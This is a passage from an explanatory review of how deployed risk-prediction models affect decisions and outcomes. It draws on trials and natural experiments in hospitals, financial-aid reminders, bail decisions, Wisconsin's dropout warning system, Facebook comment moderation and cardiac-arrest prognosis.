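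In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used real patient records from 130,000 critical care admissions to simulate the use of models that predict death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises the design and results.

| Scenario | Reported effect |
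|---|---|
| A hospital uses a mortality model and retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney injury model and then builds a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital starts using both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the model correctly leaves below the cut-off, so lower specificity means more false alarms. In the second scenario, the mortality model had never influenced anyone when the hospital built it, but its training data already reflected how doctors had responded to the other model. Checking only each model's own history would therefore miss the problem.

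A loss of specificity doesn't necessarily mean patients did worse, because a correct warning that saved a patient looks the same in the recorded outcomes as a false alarm. To tell them apart, a hospital needs to know which predictions doctors saw and acted on. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track the patients affected by predictions.

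### How much depends on the assumed reactions

A single simulated case can refute a general claim, such as that a model with a good AUC after deployment must be safe. Estimating how often deployed models do harm requires facts that are assumed in the simulations. In the radiotherapy example, the harm depends on how many patients with fast-growing tumours would survive without treatment. If 50 would survive instead of 30, the new rule would cause no additional deaths.

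The alternating scores are equally sensitive to what doctors do. If doctors reacted a quarter as strongly, the second patient's score would settle at 66%. Real doctors may also ignore a score that jumps from 5% to 99%, but the simulated ones always follow it. Vaid and colleagues used real admissions, which makes the patients more realistic, but researchers must still specify how doctors respond and how well their interventions work.

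Comparing outcomes before and after deployment would not settle these questions either, since other treatments and policies may change at the same time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, which give a random selection of caregivers access to the model. The difference in outcomes between their patients and other caregivers' patients then reflects both how caregivers respond to the forecasts and the effects of their treatments.

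## Randomised trials and experiments with risk scores

Unlike calibration, a randomised trial can show what a different policy would have led to, because chance alone decides which cases fall under which policy. Some trials randomise the action itself, such as a discount or a reminder, so researchers can use the data to compare rules for choosing who receives it. Other trials randomise whether a decision-maker sees a risk score. These measure the effect of the score as people use it, including when they ignore it, but provide much less information about other scores or cut-offs.

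### Targeting by risk and targeting by effect

To keep customers, companies often send offers to those who seem most likely to leave. In *Retention Futility* (2018), Eva Ascarza questioned this practice using field data from the wireless industry. She compared targeting by risk, the probability that a customer will leave, with targeting by "lift", how favourably the customer will respond to the offer (American Marketing Association, 2019). Lift corresponds to the reduction in risk that determines whether an action is worthwhile, and estimating it requires a trial. According to Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Ascarza found that targeting by risk performed considerably worse. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* also ranks customers by the offer's effect, but counts its effect on both departures and later revenue, minus the offer's cost. In two field experiments,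 campaigns using this ranking were more profitable than those using competing models.

Athey and colleagues provide more detailed evidence from a 2017 trial by the City University of New York and the organisation ideas42. The trial included 25,167 students at three community colleges who had not yet renewed their applications for federal financial aid. A random half received extra text messages and emails reminding them to renew. By the June deadline, 37% of students had renewed without the extra reminders and 43% with them, a difference of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval about 5.2 to 7.6). A second trial in 2018, with 40,638 students, found an effect of 12.1 points.

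Athey and colleagues compared rules for choosing which students to remind if the university could remind only half of them. Like Kim and Perdomo, they estimated each rule's results from the cases in which the random assignment matched the rule. They developed each rule on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been used for testing. The table shows the results for 2017. The "full gain" is the increase in renewals from reminding everyone.

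| Rule for choosing half of the students | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Lowest predicted chance of renewing | Less than a third |
| Random choice | Half |
| Largest effect, estimated directly from the trial | 68% (95% interval 60% to 77%) |
| Largest effect, calculated from the predicted chance of renewing | 75% (95% interval 67% to 84%) |

Reminding the students who seemed to need it most was worse than choosing students at random. It would have raised renewals from 36.5% to about 38.5%, compared with 41.2% when choosing students by a direct estimate of the reminder's effect. Athey and colleagues suggest that a text message is too weak to persuade students who are unlikely to renew, and works best on those already close to renewing. For example, students who had dropped out by the time of the reminders responded less than those still enrolled.

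The most successful rule assumed that a reminder adds the same amount β to every student's log-odds of renewing. If p₀ is a student's chance of renewing without a reminder and p₁ the chance with one, then

log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] = log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] + β.

With β = 0.25, which roughly matches the average effect in 2017, a reminder raises a 5% chance to 6.3%, a 50% chance to 56.2% and a 90% chance to 92%. The increase is largest for students whose chance is near 50%.

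This rule uses the same predictions as risk targeting but leads to a different conclusion. Risk predictions can be enough on their own if one knows which end of the ranking to start from. Reminding the students who were *most* likely to renew worked well, and it worked better than targeting by a direct estimate of the effect when the university could remind a large share of students. This may be because, under the formula, ranking students by effect is the same as ranking them by their chance of renewing if no student has a better than even chance. Athey and colleagues also cite Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022), who found that ranking people by a predicted outcome can be better than ranking them by a noisy estimate of the effect. But before the trial, it would have been just as plausible to start with the students least likely to renew.

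The direct estimates were poorly calibrated, but they ranked students well enough to beat random choice. Athey and colleagues checked whether differences in predicted effects matched real differences. A slope of 1 would have meant that they did, but the slopes were between 0.55 and 0.79, so the estimates exaggerated how much the effects differed between students. Where the model predicted a ten-point difference between two groups, the real difference was about six to eight points.

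Anti-poverty programmes have a separate reason to target the people who are worst off, because the same gain may matter more to them. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to predict both how poor households in Kenya were and how much they would benefit from a charity's cash transfers. Under standard measures of social welfare, choosing households only by their poverty was unattractive unless the planner's preferences were extremely redistributive. Their 2022 working paper was less favourable to this rule, finding it generally unattractive even for highly redistributive planners. It also reported that planners who used simpler prediction models could reach different conclusions.

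Which household should receive a transfer can depend on the planner's values. If a transfer would raise a poor household's income by $60 and a less poor household's by $100, the poor household is the better choice for anyone who values an extra dollar there at least 1.67 times as much. A trial can estimate the two gains, but the relative value of a dollar to each household is an ethical judgement.

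### Showing a judge the score

When people are arrested in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release them on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. In a trial there, the judge saw a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in a random half of cases. The assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to predict failure to appear in court, new crimes and new violent crimes. A fixed formula turns these predictions into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. Imai and colleagues published an analysis of the interim data in 2023. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed a slightly updated version, with 1,891 cases, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

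The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the score and 75.5% with it, an increase of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Use of cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the score and 25.6% with it. The judge would have imposed cash bail on about 36% of people if he or she had followed the recommendation in every case.

To find out whether the score improved decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues had to deal with selective labels. If the judge demands cash bail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved on a signature bond. Let D be 1 for cash bail and 0 for a signature bond, and let Y₀ be 1 if the person would misbehave on a signature bond and 0 otherwise. The judge's error rate is

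P(D = 0, Y₀ = 1) + P(D = 1, Y₀ = 0).

The records show the first term, the share of people who got a signature bond and misbehaved. They don't show the second, the share who had to post bail needlessly, but we can write it as

P(Y₀ = 0) − P(D = 0, Y₀ = 0).

We don't know P(Y₀ = 0), the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. But randomisation makes this share the same on average with and without the score, so it cancels when we subtract one error rate from the other.

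For example, suppose each arm has 1,000 cases and 750 signature bonds. Without the score, 600 of the people given these bonds behave well and 150 don't. With it, 620 behave well and 130 don't. The judge using the score therefore gives signature bonds to 20 fewer people who misbehave and spares 20 more well-behaved people from cash bail. The score prevents 40 errors, although we still don't know how many errors there were in total.

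The calculation assumes that the score affects behaviour only through the judge's decision. The assumption would fail if the judge told arrested people their scores and this changed how they behaved. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore require that they don't know whether the judge has seen a score.

In the real data, the score didn't significantly change the judge's error rate for any of the three kinds of misconduct, and the estimates were fairly precise. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for when the score would be most useful. The best simple rule showed it to the judge only when several risks were high, and reduced the error rate by one percentage point compared with never showing it.

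They also asked what would have happened if the recommendation had replaced the judge. The trial didn't test this, but it limits the possible answers. The judge's decision matched the algorithm's recommendation in most cases. Where only the algorithm recommended bail, the outcome on a signature bond is known. The relevant outcomes are missing only for people who had to post bail although the algorithm recommended a signature bond, about 7% to 9% of cases. Even with this uncertainty, following the algorithm would clearly have led to needless bail more often than the judge's decisions did. Recommendations from Llama 3, an open language model given the same information, were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

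Whether the judge is better than the algorithm overall depends on how bad each error is. For failures to appear, the judge appeared better in the data if demanding bail needlessly was at least 1.63 times as bad as giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court. For violent crime, the corresponding threshold was 0.35. The data did not establish that the algorithm was better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

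These results cover only about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. But they are consistent with other research. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews studies of AI in the courts and concludes that AI has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The trial's measure of error counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have misbehaved on a signature bond, whether or not bail would have prevented the misconduct. The score could therefore appear to improve decisions by directing bail to people whose behaviour bail does not change. Because the trial was randomised, comparing the amount of misconduct in each arm would test whether the score reduces misconduct.

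### Models that no trial has tested

A trial of one model provides little direct evidence about its replacement, and an institution can't run a new trial after every update. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses data from an old trial to calculate the best and worst results a new model could have. Its main assumption, counterfactual correctness, is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one would have.

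Suppose that in an old trial, 100 patients received no alert and 80 survived. A new model would have raised an alert for all 100. Later diagnoses show that 60 patients had the disease and 42 of them survived. Of the 40 without the disease, 38 survived. Without further assumptions, between 0 and 100 patients might have survived with the new model. If correct alerts do no harm, at least 42 of the 60 sick patients would have survived. If false alerts do no good, at most 38 of the other 40 would have. Under both assumptions, the total is between 42 and 98.

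Further assumptions can narrow this range. Zhang and colleagues assume that people act as they would without a model when the new model raises no alert. They also assume that users trust a model more if it performs better on the kind of case they are handling. A correct prediction from a better model then leads to an outcome at least as good as the same prediction from a worse model would, and an incorrect prediction leads to one at least as bad.

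The method was tested in simulations based on the Dane County data, where an alert made the judge more likely to require bail. The original risk score runs from 1 to 6. The outcome was a separate score from 0 to 1 that rewarded appearing in court and included a small penalty for bail. The table compares the method's bounds with those from Chen and Oberst's 2025 method.

| New alert rule | Data used | Bounds | Width | Width with the earlier method | True value |
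|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score above 1 | Trial of alerts above 3 | 0.43 to 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| New score above 3 | Trial of alerts above 3 | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Original score above 3 | Records without alerts | 0.62 to 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Original score above 1 | Records without alerts | 0.35 to 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The bounds always contained the true value and were much narrower than the earlier ones. They were widest when the new rule raised many alerts that the old data didn't contain, as in the first row, where the share of people with an alert rose from 28% to 80%. Bounds that cover a third of the scale are probably too wide to show whether a court should lower its cut-off, but they could rule out some very good or very bad results.

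The method is best suited to diagnosis, because it assumes that the prediction doesn't change the correct answer and that this answer is eventually known. It is less suitable when treatment can prevent the predicted event. Counterfactual correctness can also fail in such cases, since a correct prediction that a patient will probably die might lead doctors to withdraw a treatment that gave the patient some chance of survival. Zhang and colleagues provide a partial test of counterfactual correctness for trials of two or more models. If cases on which the models disagree turn out better with the incorrect prediction, the assumption is false, but passing the test doesn't prove that it is true.

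### Calibration and human decisions

The proof that calibrated forecasts leave no regret assumes that people choose the best response to the number they see. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibration changes what people do in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* They recruited 150 people online for an experiment with rain forecasts and 175 for one with loans. Each person saw predictions for 20 scenarios from one of five versions of a forecasting system.

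In the rain experiment, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing the forecast. In the loan experiment, participants first rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise their rating. They earned up to 10 cents for each good decision and lost up to 10 cents for each bad one. In both experiments, participants then learned what had happened and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

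One version of the system showed the raw output of a neural network, and another showed the same output after calibration by isotonic regression. Calibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Yet it barely changed the correlation between people's ratings and the forecasts, and it didn't significantly change their trust in the system.

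Two other versions adjusted the forecasts for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological theory of decisions under risk, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Nizri and colleagues used the weighting function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.71.

With this function, a stated chance of 90% feels like 79%, and one of 10% feels like 17%. The adjustment approximately reverses this distortion, so the system shows a little over 90% when the real chance is 79%. In both of Nizri and colleagues' experiments, people's ratings followed the adjusted forecasts significantly more closely than the unadjusted calibrated forecasts. The fifth version showed similar numbers but paired them with random outcomes. People's ratings followed these forecasts less closely, so the improvement did not come from the numbers alone.

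The adjusted forecasts are miscalibrated on purpose, so anyone who takes them literally will overestimate high probabilities. Nizri and colleagues cite Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), who found that overstating an AI system's confidence made people's final answers more accurate. Their own experiment doesn't show this benefit, because a high correlation means only that people followed the forecasts closely. Someone who correctly applies a cut-off of 50% would treat forecasts of 60% and 90% alike, which lowers the correlation.

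Each version had only 30 or 35 people, and the stakes were low. The outcomes came from existing weather and loan records, so no decision could change them. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people respond to a probability in this simplest case.

### Randomising the predictions themselves

Gower-Winter and Krempl's test for whether predictions affect outcomes, Outcome Performativity A/B Detection, assigns each case a prediction of "yes" or "no" at random and compares the outcomes of the two groups. An institution can run the test before it trains a model, so it could discover any such effect before deployment.

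They derived the formula for the required sample size and also ran simulations to see how often the test detects a real effect. They use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for combinations of effect size and number of cases where the effect is too small to detect. If the event happens about half the time, the formula implies that a difference of √(1.92/N), with N cases per group, is just large enough for the expected result to reach significance. This is about 14 percentage points for 100 cases per group, 4.4 points for 1,000 and 1.4 points for 10,000.

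Gower-Winter and Krempl found no data set designed to study this question, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items on its page at random. They treated an item's position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87).

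| Sample size | Detection rate, men's section | Detection rate, women's section |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| 100,000 | 52.3% | 1.6% |

The women's section gives a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, which should be about 5% or less if position has no effect there. In the men's section, the test detected the effect only about half the time even with 100,000 cases, because the effect was tiny and clicks were rare. The study demonstrates the statistics well, but it isn't direct evidence that forecasts change behaviour, because the shop chooses each item's position and shoppers never see a prediction.

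The test can also miss large effects that cancel out. Suppose a forecast of success makes half of a group work harder, raising their chance of passing an exam by ten percentage points, and makes the other half complacent, lowering theirs by the same amount. The average doesn't change, so the test detects no effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their method can therefore show that predictions affect outcomes, but not that they don't. Comparing the effect within subgroups would help, but the samples would be smaller.

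Randomising predictions may also be unethical. In a hospital, it could mean giving some patients palliative care when they might have been cured. Where a predictive model's effects are small and experiments are costly or unethical, Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that deploying the model may be inappropriate unless its effects can be detected another way.

### Long-term effects, spillovers and public rules

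Trials usually measure outcomes that arrive quickly. The trial in New York counted aid renewals by a deadline a few months away, but that count doesn't measure how many more students eventually graduated. Some effects of a score may not appear until it has been updated several times. For example, a trial that kept the first score in use throughout would not find the alternating risk scores in the simulations by Liley and colleagues. A judge or doctor may also rely on a score more, or less, after several years than in the first few months.

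Spillovers are a problem because the usual analysis assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Some of the reminders in New York told students to visit a financial aid office. If reminding twice as many students led to long queues there, the effect per student would be smaller than in the trial. In Dane County, the same judge decided cases with and without the score. If the judge learned from the scores to look for the same risk factors in cases without them, decisions in the two groups would become more alike and the trial would underestimate the score's effect.

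People in a trial also tend not to react to the rule, because they don't know about it or can't predict how it will apply to them. Once customers learn how a company targets its discounts, they may have a reason to threaten to leave, even if the company targets by effect, because the discounts then go to those who seem easiest to persuade to stay.

Randomising whole hospitals, schools or counties would capture more of these reactions, because everyone in a place would live under the same rule. But this requires many more people. If m people in each hospital take part and a share ρ of the variation in outcomes is between hospitals, the effective sample size is the number of participants divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 40 hospitals, 500 patients in each and ρ = 0.02, the 20,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,800 patients randomised individually. If a rule takes effect across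 a whole country at once, there is no group left to randomise, and researchers have to rely on records.

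## Records and natural experiments from risk scores in use

A threshold rule treats people with nearly identical scores differently, so an institution that has used one for a while may have a natural experiment in its records. Researchers have used such records to study school pupils labeled high-risk and Facebook users whose comments a classifier deleted. In other settings, such as bail and intensive care, the decision also determines whether anyone learns the outcome, so the records are missing outcomes where they would be most useful as evidence.

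### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

A regression discontinuity design compares outcomes just above and just below a cut-off. For example, if a school helps every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below 78%, and the graduation rate changes abruptly at that cut-off, the help is the likely cause.

Let s be the score, c the cut-off, and T equal to 1 for people on the side that gets the treatment. Researchers keep only the cases within a distance h of the cut-off and fit

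Y = α + τ × T + γ × (s − c) + β × T × (s − c).

This fits a straight line to the outcomes on each side of the cut-off, and τ is the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. The slopes matter because outcomes usually vary with the score even without the help. If the graduation rate rises by one percentage point for each point of the score, pupils within a point below the cut-off will graduate about one percentage point less often than those within a point above it, even if the help does nothing. A wider window includes more cases but relies more on the true relationship being straight on each side. The bias grows like h², while the random error shrinks like 1/√n for n cases.

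The design assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off and that people can't choose which side they fall on. Researchers check this by looking for unusually many cases just past the cut-off, and by comparing cases just above and just below it on characteristics that the decision could not have affected.

τ is the average effect on people at the cut-off, so it can help an institution decide whether to move the cut-off slightly, but not how to treat people with much higher or lower scores.

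### Wisconsin's dropout score

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 features to predict whether each middle-school pupil would finish high school on time. The department told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar earlier pupils had graduated on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using data on about 215,000 pupils with a score from eighth grade and a known outcome.

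The system also labelled pupils using a cut-off of 78.5% and a margin of error, which was about three points for nearly everyone. Pupils who were below the cut-off even with the margin added were labelled "high risk", and those who were above it even with the margin subtracted were labelled "low risk".

| Label | Approximate score | Share of pupils | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Below 75.5 | 11% | Just under 70% |
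| Moderate risk | 75.5 to 81.5 | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | Above 81.5 | 83% | Nearly 97% |

The AUC was 0.80, so the scores ranked pupils fairly well, but they were poorly calibrated and consistently understated the chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues call this benign for the population as a whole, because schools used the scores to rank pupils and a higher score did mean a higher graduation rate. But the size of the error differed between groups. Among pupils with an actual 80% chance of graduating, White pupils scored about 35 and non-White pupils about 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached these White pupils first, although both groups were at equal risk.

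Successful help would also make the scores look too pessimistic, as Kim and Perdomo pointed out. But the gaps in this example are 45 and 20 points, far larger than the effect Perdomo and colleagues found at the cut-off.

The researchers estimated that effect by comparing pupils within one point of each boundary between labels, in the roughly two thirds of districts whose staff logged on to see the scores at least once a year.

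| Change of label | Effect on graduating on time | 95% interval | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, as it is about the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But the data are also compatible with no effect. Halving the window raised the estimate to 5.7 points and doubling it lowered the estimate to 2.4, and both intervals included zero. The intervals for girls, non-White pupils and pupils who qualified for free or reduced-price lunches also included zero.

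The uncertainty is large because fewer than 1% of the pupils were near the boundary between moderate and high risk. The study would have needed about four times as many pupils there to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of 4.8 points.

Perdomo and colleagues also looked for effects away from the boundaries. They predicted graduation from the pupils' features alone, then added the system's score and label. If the score had changed outcomes, adding it could have improved the predictions, but the AUC only rose from 0.862 to 0.863. This is weak evidence of no effect, because each year's score was a fixed function of the features and the test relied on small differences between the models for different years.

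Even a precise estimate might not equal the system's benefit. The department advised schools to attend to high-risk pupils before moderate-risk ones. If counsellors had a fixed amount of time, pupils just above the boundary could have received less help than they would have without the scores, and this could account for some of the gap. A gap of 4.8 points could then mean that pupils just below the boundary gained 2.4 points and those just above it lost 2.4.

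### Why an accurate score may have added little

One explanation Perdomo and colleagues consider is that schools lacked the guidance and resources to turn a warning into effective help. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department did not tell schools what to do with the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. The treatment in the study is therefore the label plus whatever tutoring, counselling or neglect followed from it. The label could also have done harm. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former pupil said that labelling children "high risk" meant not giving them a chance.

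Perdomo and colleagues put more weight on another explanation, that finding the pupils who need help was never the hard part. Wisconsin's school districts are heavily segregated by income, and five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all dropouts. The researchers trained one model on all the features and another only on features of the school and district, such as average test scores and household income. From a test set of about 40,000 pupils, they compared the 11% with the lowest predicted chance of graduating under each model. The graduation rate was 61% in the group selected by the full model and 68% in the group selected by the school-based model.

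They argue that this difference doesn't matter for targeting. If some form of help raises any pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it helps a pupil at 61% as much as one at 68%. Only pupils already above 95% would gain less. With about 65,000 pupils per grade, helping 11% of them would produce about 360 more graduates, whichever model was used to choose them.

The argument depends on help having the same effect in both groups, and the Wisconsin data are too noisy to test this properly. In the trial of financial aid reminders, effects differed so much that reminding the students least likely to renew was worse than choosing at random. If help with schoolwork also does less for those at highest risk, the school-based list could even be better, because its pupils had better attendance and test scores and were closer to graduating. If intensive help works best for those furthest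 behind, the individual scores would be more useful. The school-based list also misses struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of the test pupils were outside its high-risk group but had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model.

Wisconsin DPI withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, saying it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs. In their study, which appeared at a conference in June 2025, Perdomo and colleagues concluded that they could not reliably rule out the possibility that the scores had no benefit.

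Evidence from other early warning systems is similar. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial in 73 schools that began in 2014 and found a small reduction in chronic absence after a year, but no effect on suspensions or low grades. A second trial, in 41 schools, had similar results. Canbolat (2024) used several cut-offs in a large urban district's system to estimate its effect on absence. According to Education Research Report's summary, *Effect of Early Warning System on Student Absence* (2024), the system reduced chronic absence among better-off pupils but had no significant effect among disadvantaged ones. The same warning can therefore have different effects, perhaps because some families are more able to respond. Indiana University's *Early Warning for Whom?* cautions that results from a single district may not apply elsewhere.

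### Deleting comments on Facebook

Social media companies rarely run trials of moderation, because a control group would leave harmful posts online. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used Facebook's cut-offs instead. Their data, from June to August 2022, include 412 million public comments by 1.3 million adult US users. One of the three researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

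A classifier gave each comment a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break Facebook's rules on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one cut-off, so readers saw them only if they chose to display all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a second, higher cut-off and warned their authors. Authors with a recent violation were also barred from posting for a day. The study doesn't disclose the cut-offs.

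Crossing a cut-off did not settle a comment's fate. Facebook could delete a comment with a lower score after a user reported it, and other systems could exempt one with a higher score. The researchers therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the design, which divides one jump by another:

effect of deletion = (jump in the outcome) / (jump in the probability of deletion).

For example, if crossing the cut-off makes deletion 50 percentage points more likely and lowers the average number of later violations by 0.06, a deletion prevents 0.12 later violations on average. This is the effect for comments that Facebook deleted only because their score crossed the cut-off.

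For each user, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues took the first comment with a score within five points of a cut-off and followed the user for up to four weeks. They measured rule-breaking by counting the later posts and comments that Facebook hid or deleted. The table shows the effect of a deletion on users without a recent violation, with 95% intervals.

| Follow-up | Change in posts and comments | Change in hidden or deleted items |
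|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| 14 days | −5.7 (−9.3 to −2.2) | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.09) |
| 21 days | −4.0 (−9.4 to 1.5) | −0.20 (−0.27 to −0.12) |
| 28 days | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |

Users just below the cut-off averaged 13 posts and comments in the first week, of which Facebook hid or deleted 0.23. Relative to these averages, a deletion reduced activity by about a third and measured violations by about half. Among users with a recent violation, the reductions in violations were similar and significant in three of the four periods, but the changes in activity were not significant.

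Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. The evidence for deterrence is strong, at least by their measure, but it is weaker for the claim that people went back to commenting as before, because the interval for 28 days is wide enough to include reductions larger than the one in the first week.

In threads with at most 20 earlier comments, deletion also reduced the number of later comments by 13.2 (95% interval 5.1 to 21.2) and the number of later violations by 0.95 (0.30 to 1.59). Threads just below the cut-off averaged 27.7 later comments and 1.5 violations. Leaving out the person whose comment was deleted hardly changed the effect on violations, so other people must also have broken the rules less. Much of the drop in violations may be because the conversations were shorter, since on these averages the share of comments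 that broke the rules fell only from about 5.4% to 3.8%. Deletion had no significant effect in longer threads.

Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured. For users without a recent violation, the estimated change in later violations over seven days was 0.007, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.026. This rules out a reduction even a tenth as large as the one from deletion. However, hiding applies at a lower cut-off and might have a larger effect at a higher one. The comparison also can't separate the effect of removing a comment from that of the warning, because only deletion led to a warning. Since Facebook would otherwise have hidden the comments it deleted, the estimates for deletion measure its additional effect over hiding.

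Checks supported the design. Comments did not pile up on either side of the cut-offs, and users whose comments fell on opposite sides had behaved similarly before posting them.

The moderation system itself supplied the measure of rule-breaking, a problem these checks can't address. Users who learned to word their threats so that the classifier missed them would look the same as users who had stopped making threats. In the language of performative prediction, Facebook may have changed the features of the comments without changing what people meant by them. Human reviewers could distinguish users who evaded the classifier from those who stopped making threats by assessing a random sample of later comments without seeing their scores.

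### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

Regression discontinuity requires outcomes on both sides of the cut-off. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) studies bail cases, where courts lack these outcomes because a defendant who waits in jail has no chance to reoffend. The records therefore have selective labels, as in the Dane County trial. Random assignment made the missing outcomes cancel out in that trial, but ordinary records don't come from random assignment.

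Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 140 of them reoffend. If the court had released everyone, the total could have been anything from 140 to 440. A model trained on data that counts the 300 jailed defendants as people who didn't reoffend will predict low risk for the types of people judges jail. A model trained only on the other 700 avoids this mistake, but its data include no outcomes for the people judges thought most dangerous.

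One way to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released is to give each of them the outcome rate of released defendants with the same recorded features. Another is to weight the released defendants, so that someone whose recorded features gave them a 25% chance of release counts as four people. Both methods assume that nothing unmeasured affects both the release decision and the outcome. But judges see things that the records omit, such as a defendant's behaviour in court. If jailed defendants are more dangerous than released defendants with the same records, both methods will underestimate their risk, and an algorithm that would release more of them will look safer than it is.

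Researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by using differences between judges. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with using such differences to avoid filling in every missing outcome. For example, two judges might each see 100 similar defendants.

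1. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 reoffend. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 reoffend.
2. An algorithm ranks the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released, and we suppose that the court had also jailed the ten with the highest risk scores.
3. The records show that six of those ten reoffended. That leaves 12 reoffenders among the other 80.
4. Both policies now release 80 people. The strict judge's decisions lead to 15 new offences, and the lenient judge's decisions with the algorithm's additions lead to 12.

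The outcomes are all known because the algorithm only jails people whom the lenient judge released. For the same reason, the method can't evaluate an algorithm that would release people whom the lenient judge jailed. It also requires the two judges to receive similar cases, which is plausible if the court assigns cases at random. The result depends partly on the lenient judge, who had already jailed ten defendants using information that the algorithm may not have, so an algorithm working alone could do worse.

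### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

A forecast that a patient won't recover can fulfil itself if it leads doctors to withdraw life support. This can happen to patients who are still in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. Suppose 100 of these patients each have a forecast 1% chance of recovery, but their chance with continued treatment is 10%. If doctors withdraw treatment from all of them, none recovers, and the forecast looks almost perfectly calibrated. The data don't show that about ten of them would have recovered with continued treatment.

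Shen and colleagues studied this problem in the records of 2,497 patients whom one centre treated between January 2010 and July 2022. The outcome under continued treatment is known for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 recovered. It is unknown for the other 1,429, either because doctors withdrew or limited treatment or because another event, such as organ failure or a second arrest, happened first. The recovery rate with continued treatment could therefore be anywhere from 29%, if none of these 1,429 patients would have recovered, to 86%, if all of them would have.

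Experts had reviewed each of the 1,429 cases for an earlier clinical study. Three to five of them read an anonymous summary of each case and estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven categories, ranging from no chance to more likely than not. Shen and colleagues converted the answers into probabilities and averaged them for each patient. They then trained neural networks to minimise

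loss on known outcomes + λ × average of (forecast − experts' average)²,

where the second term covers the patients with unknown outcomes. A higher λ brings the forecasts closer to the experts' judgements. In the two models that used these judgements, the researchers also gave extra weight to patients with known bad outcomes. The table shows results for patients who were not in the training data.

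| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Squared error, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate use of experts (λ = 0.5) | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong use of experts (λ = 4) | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

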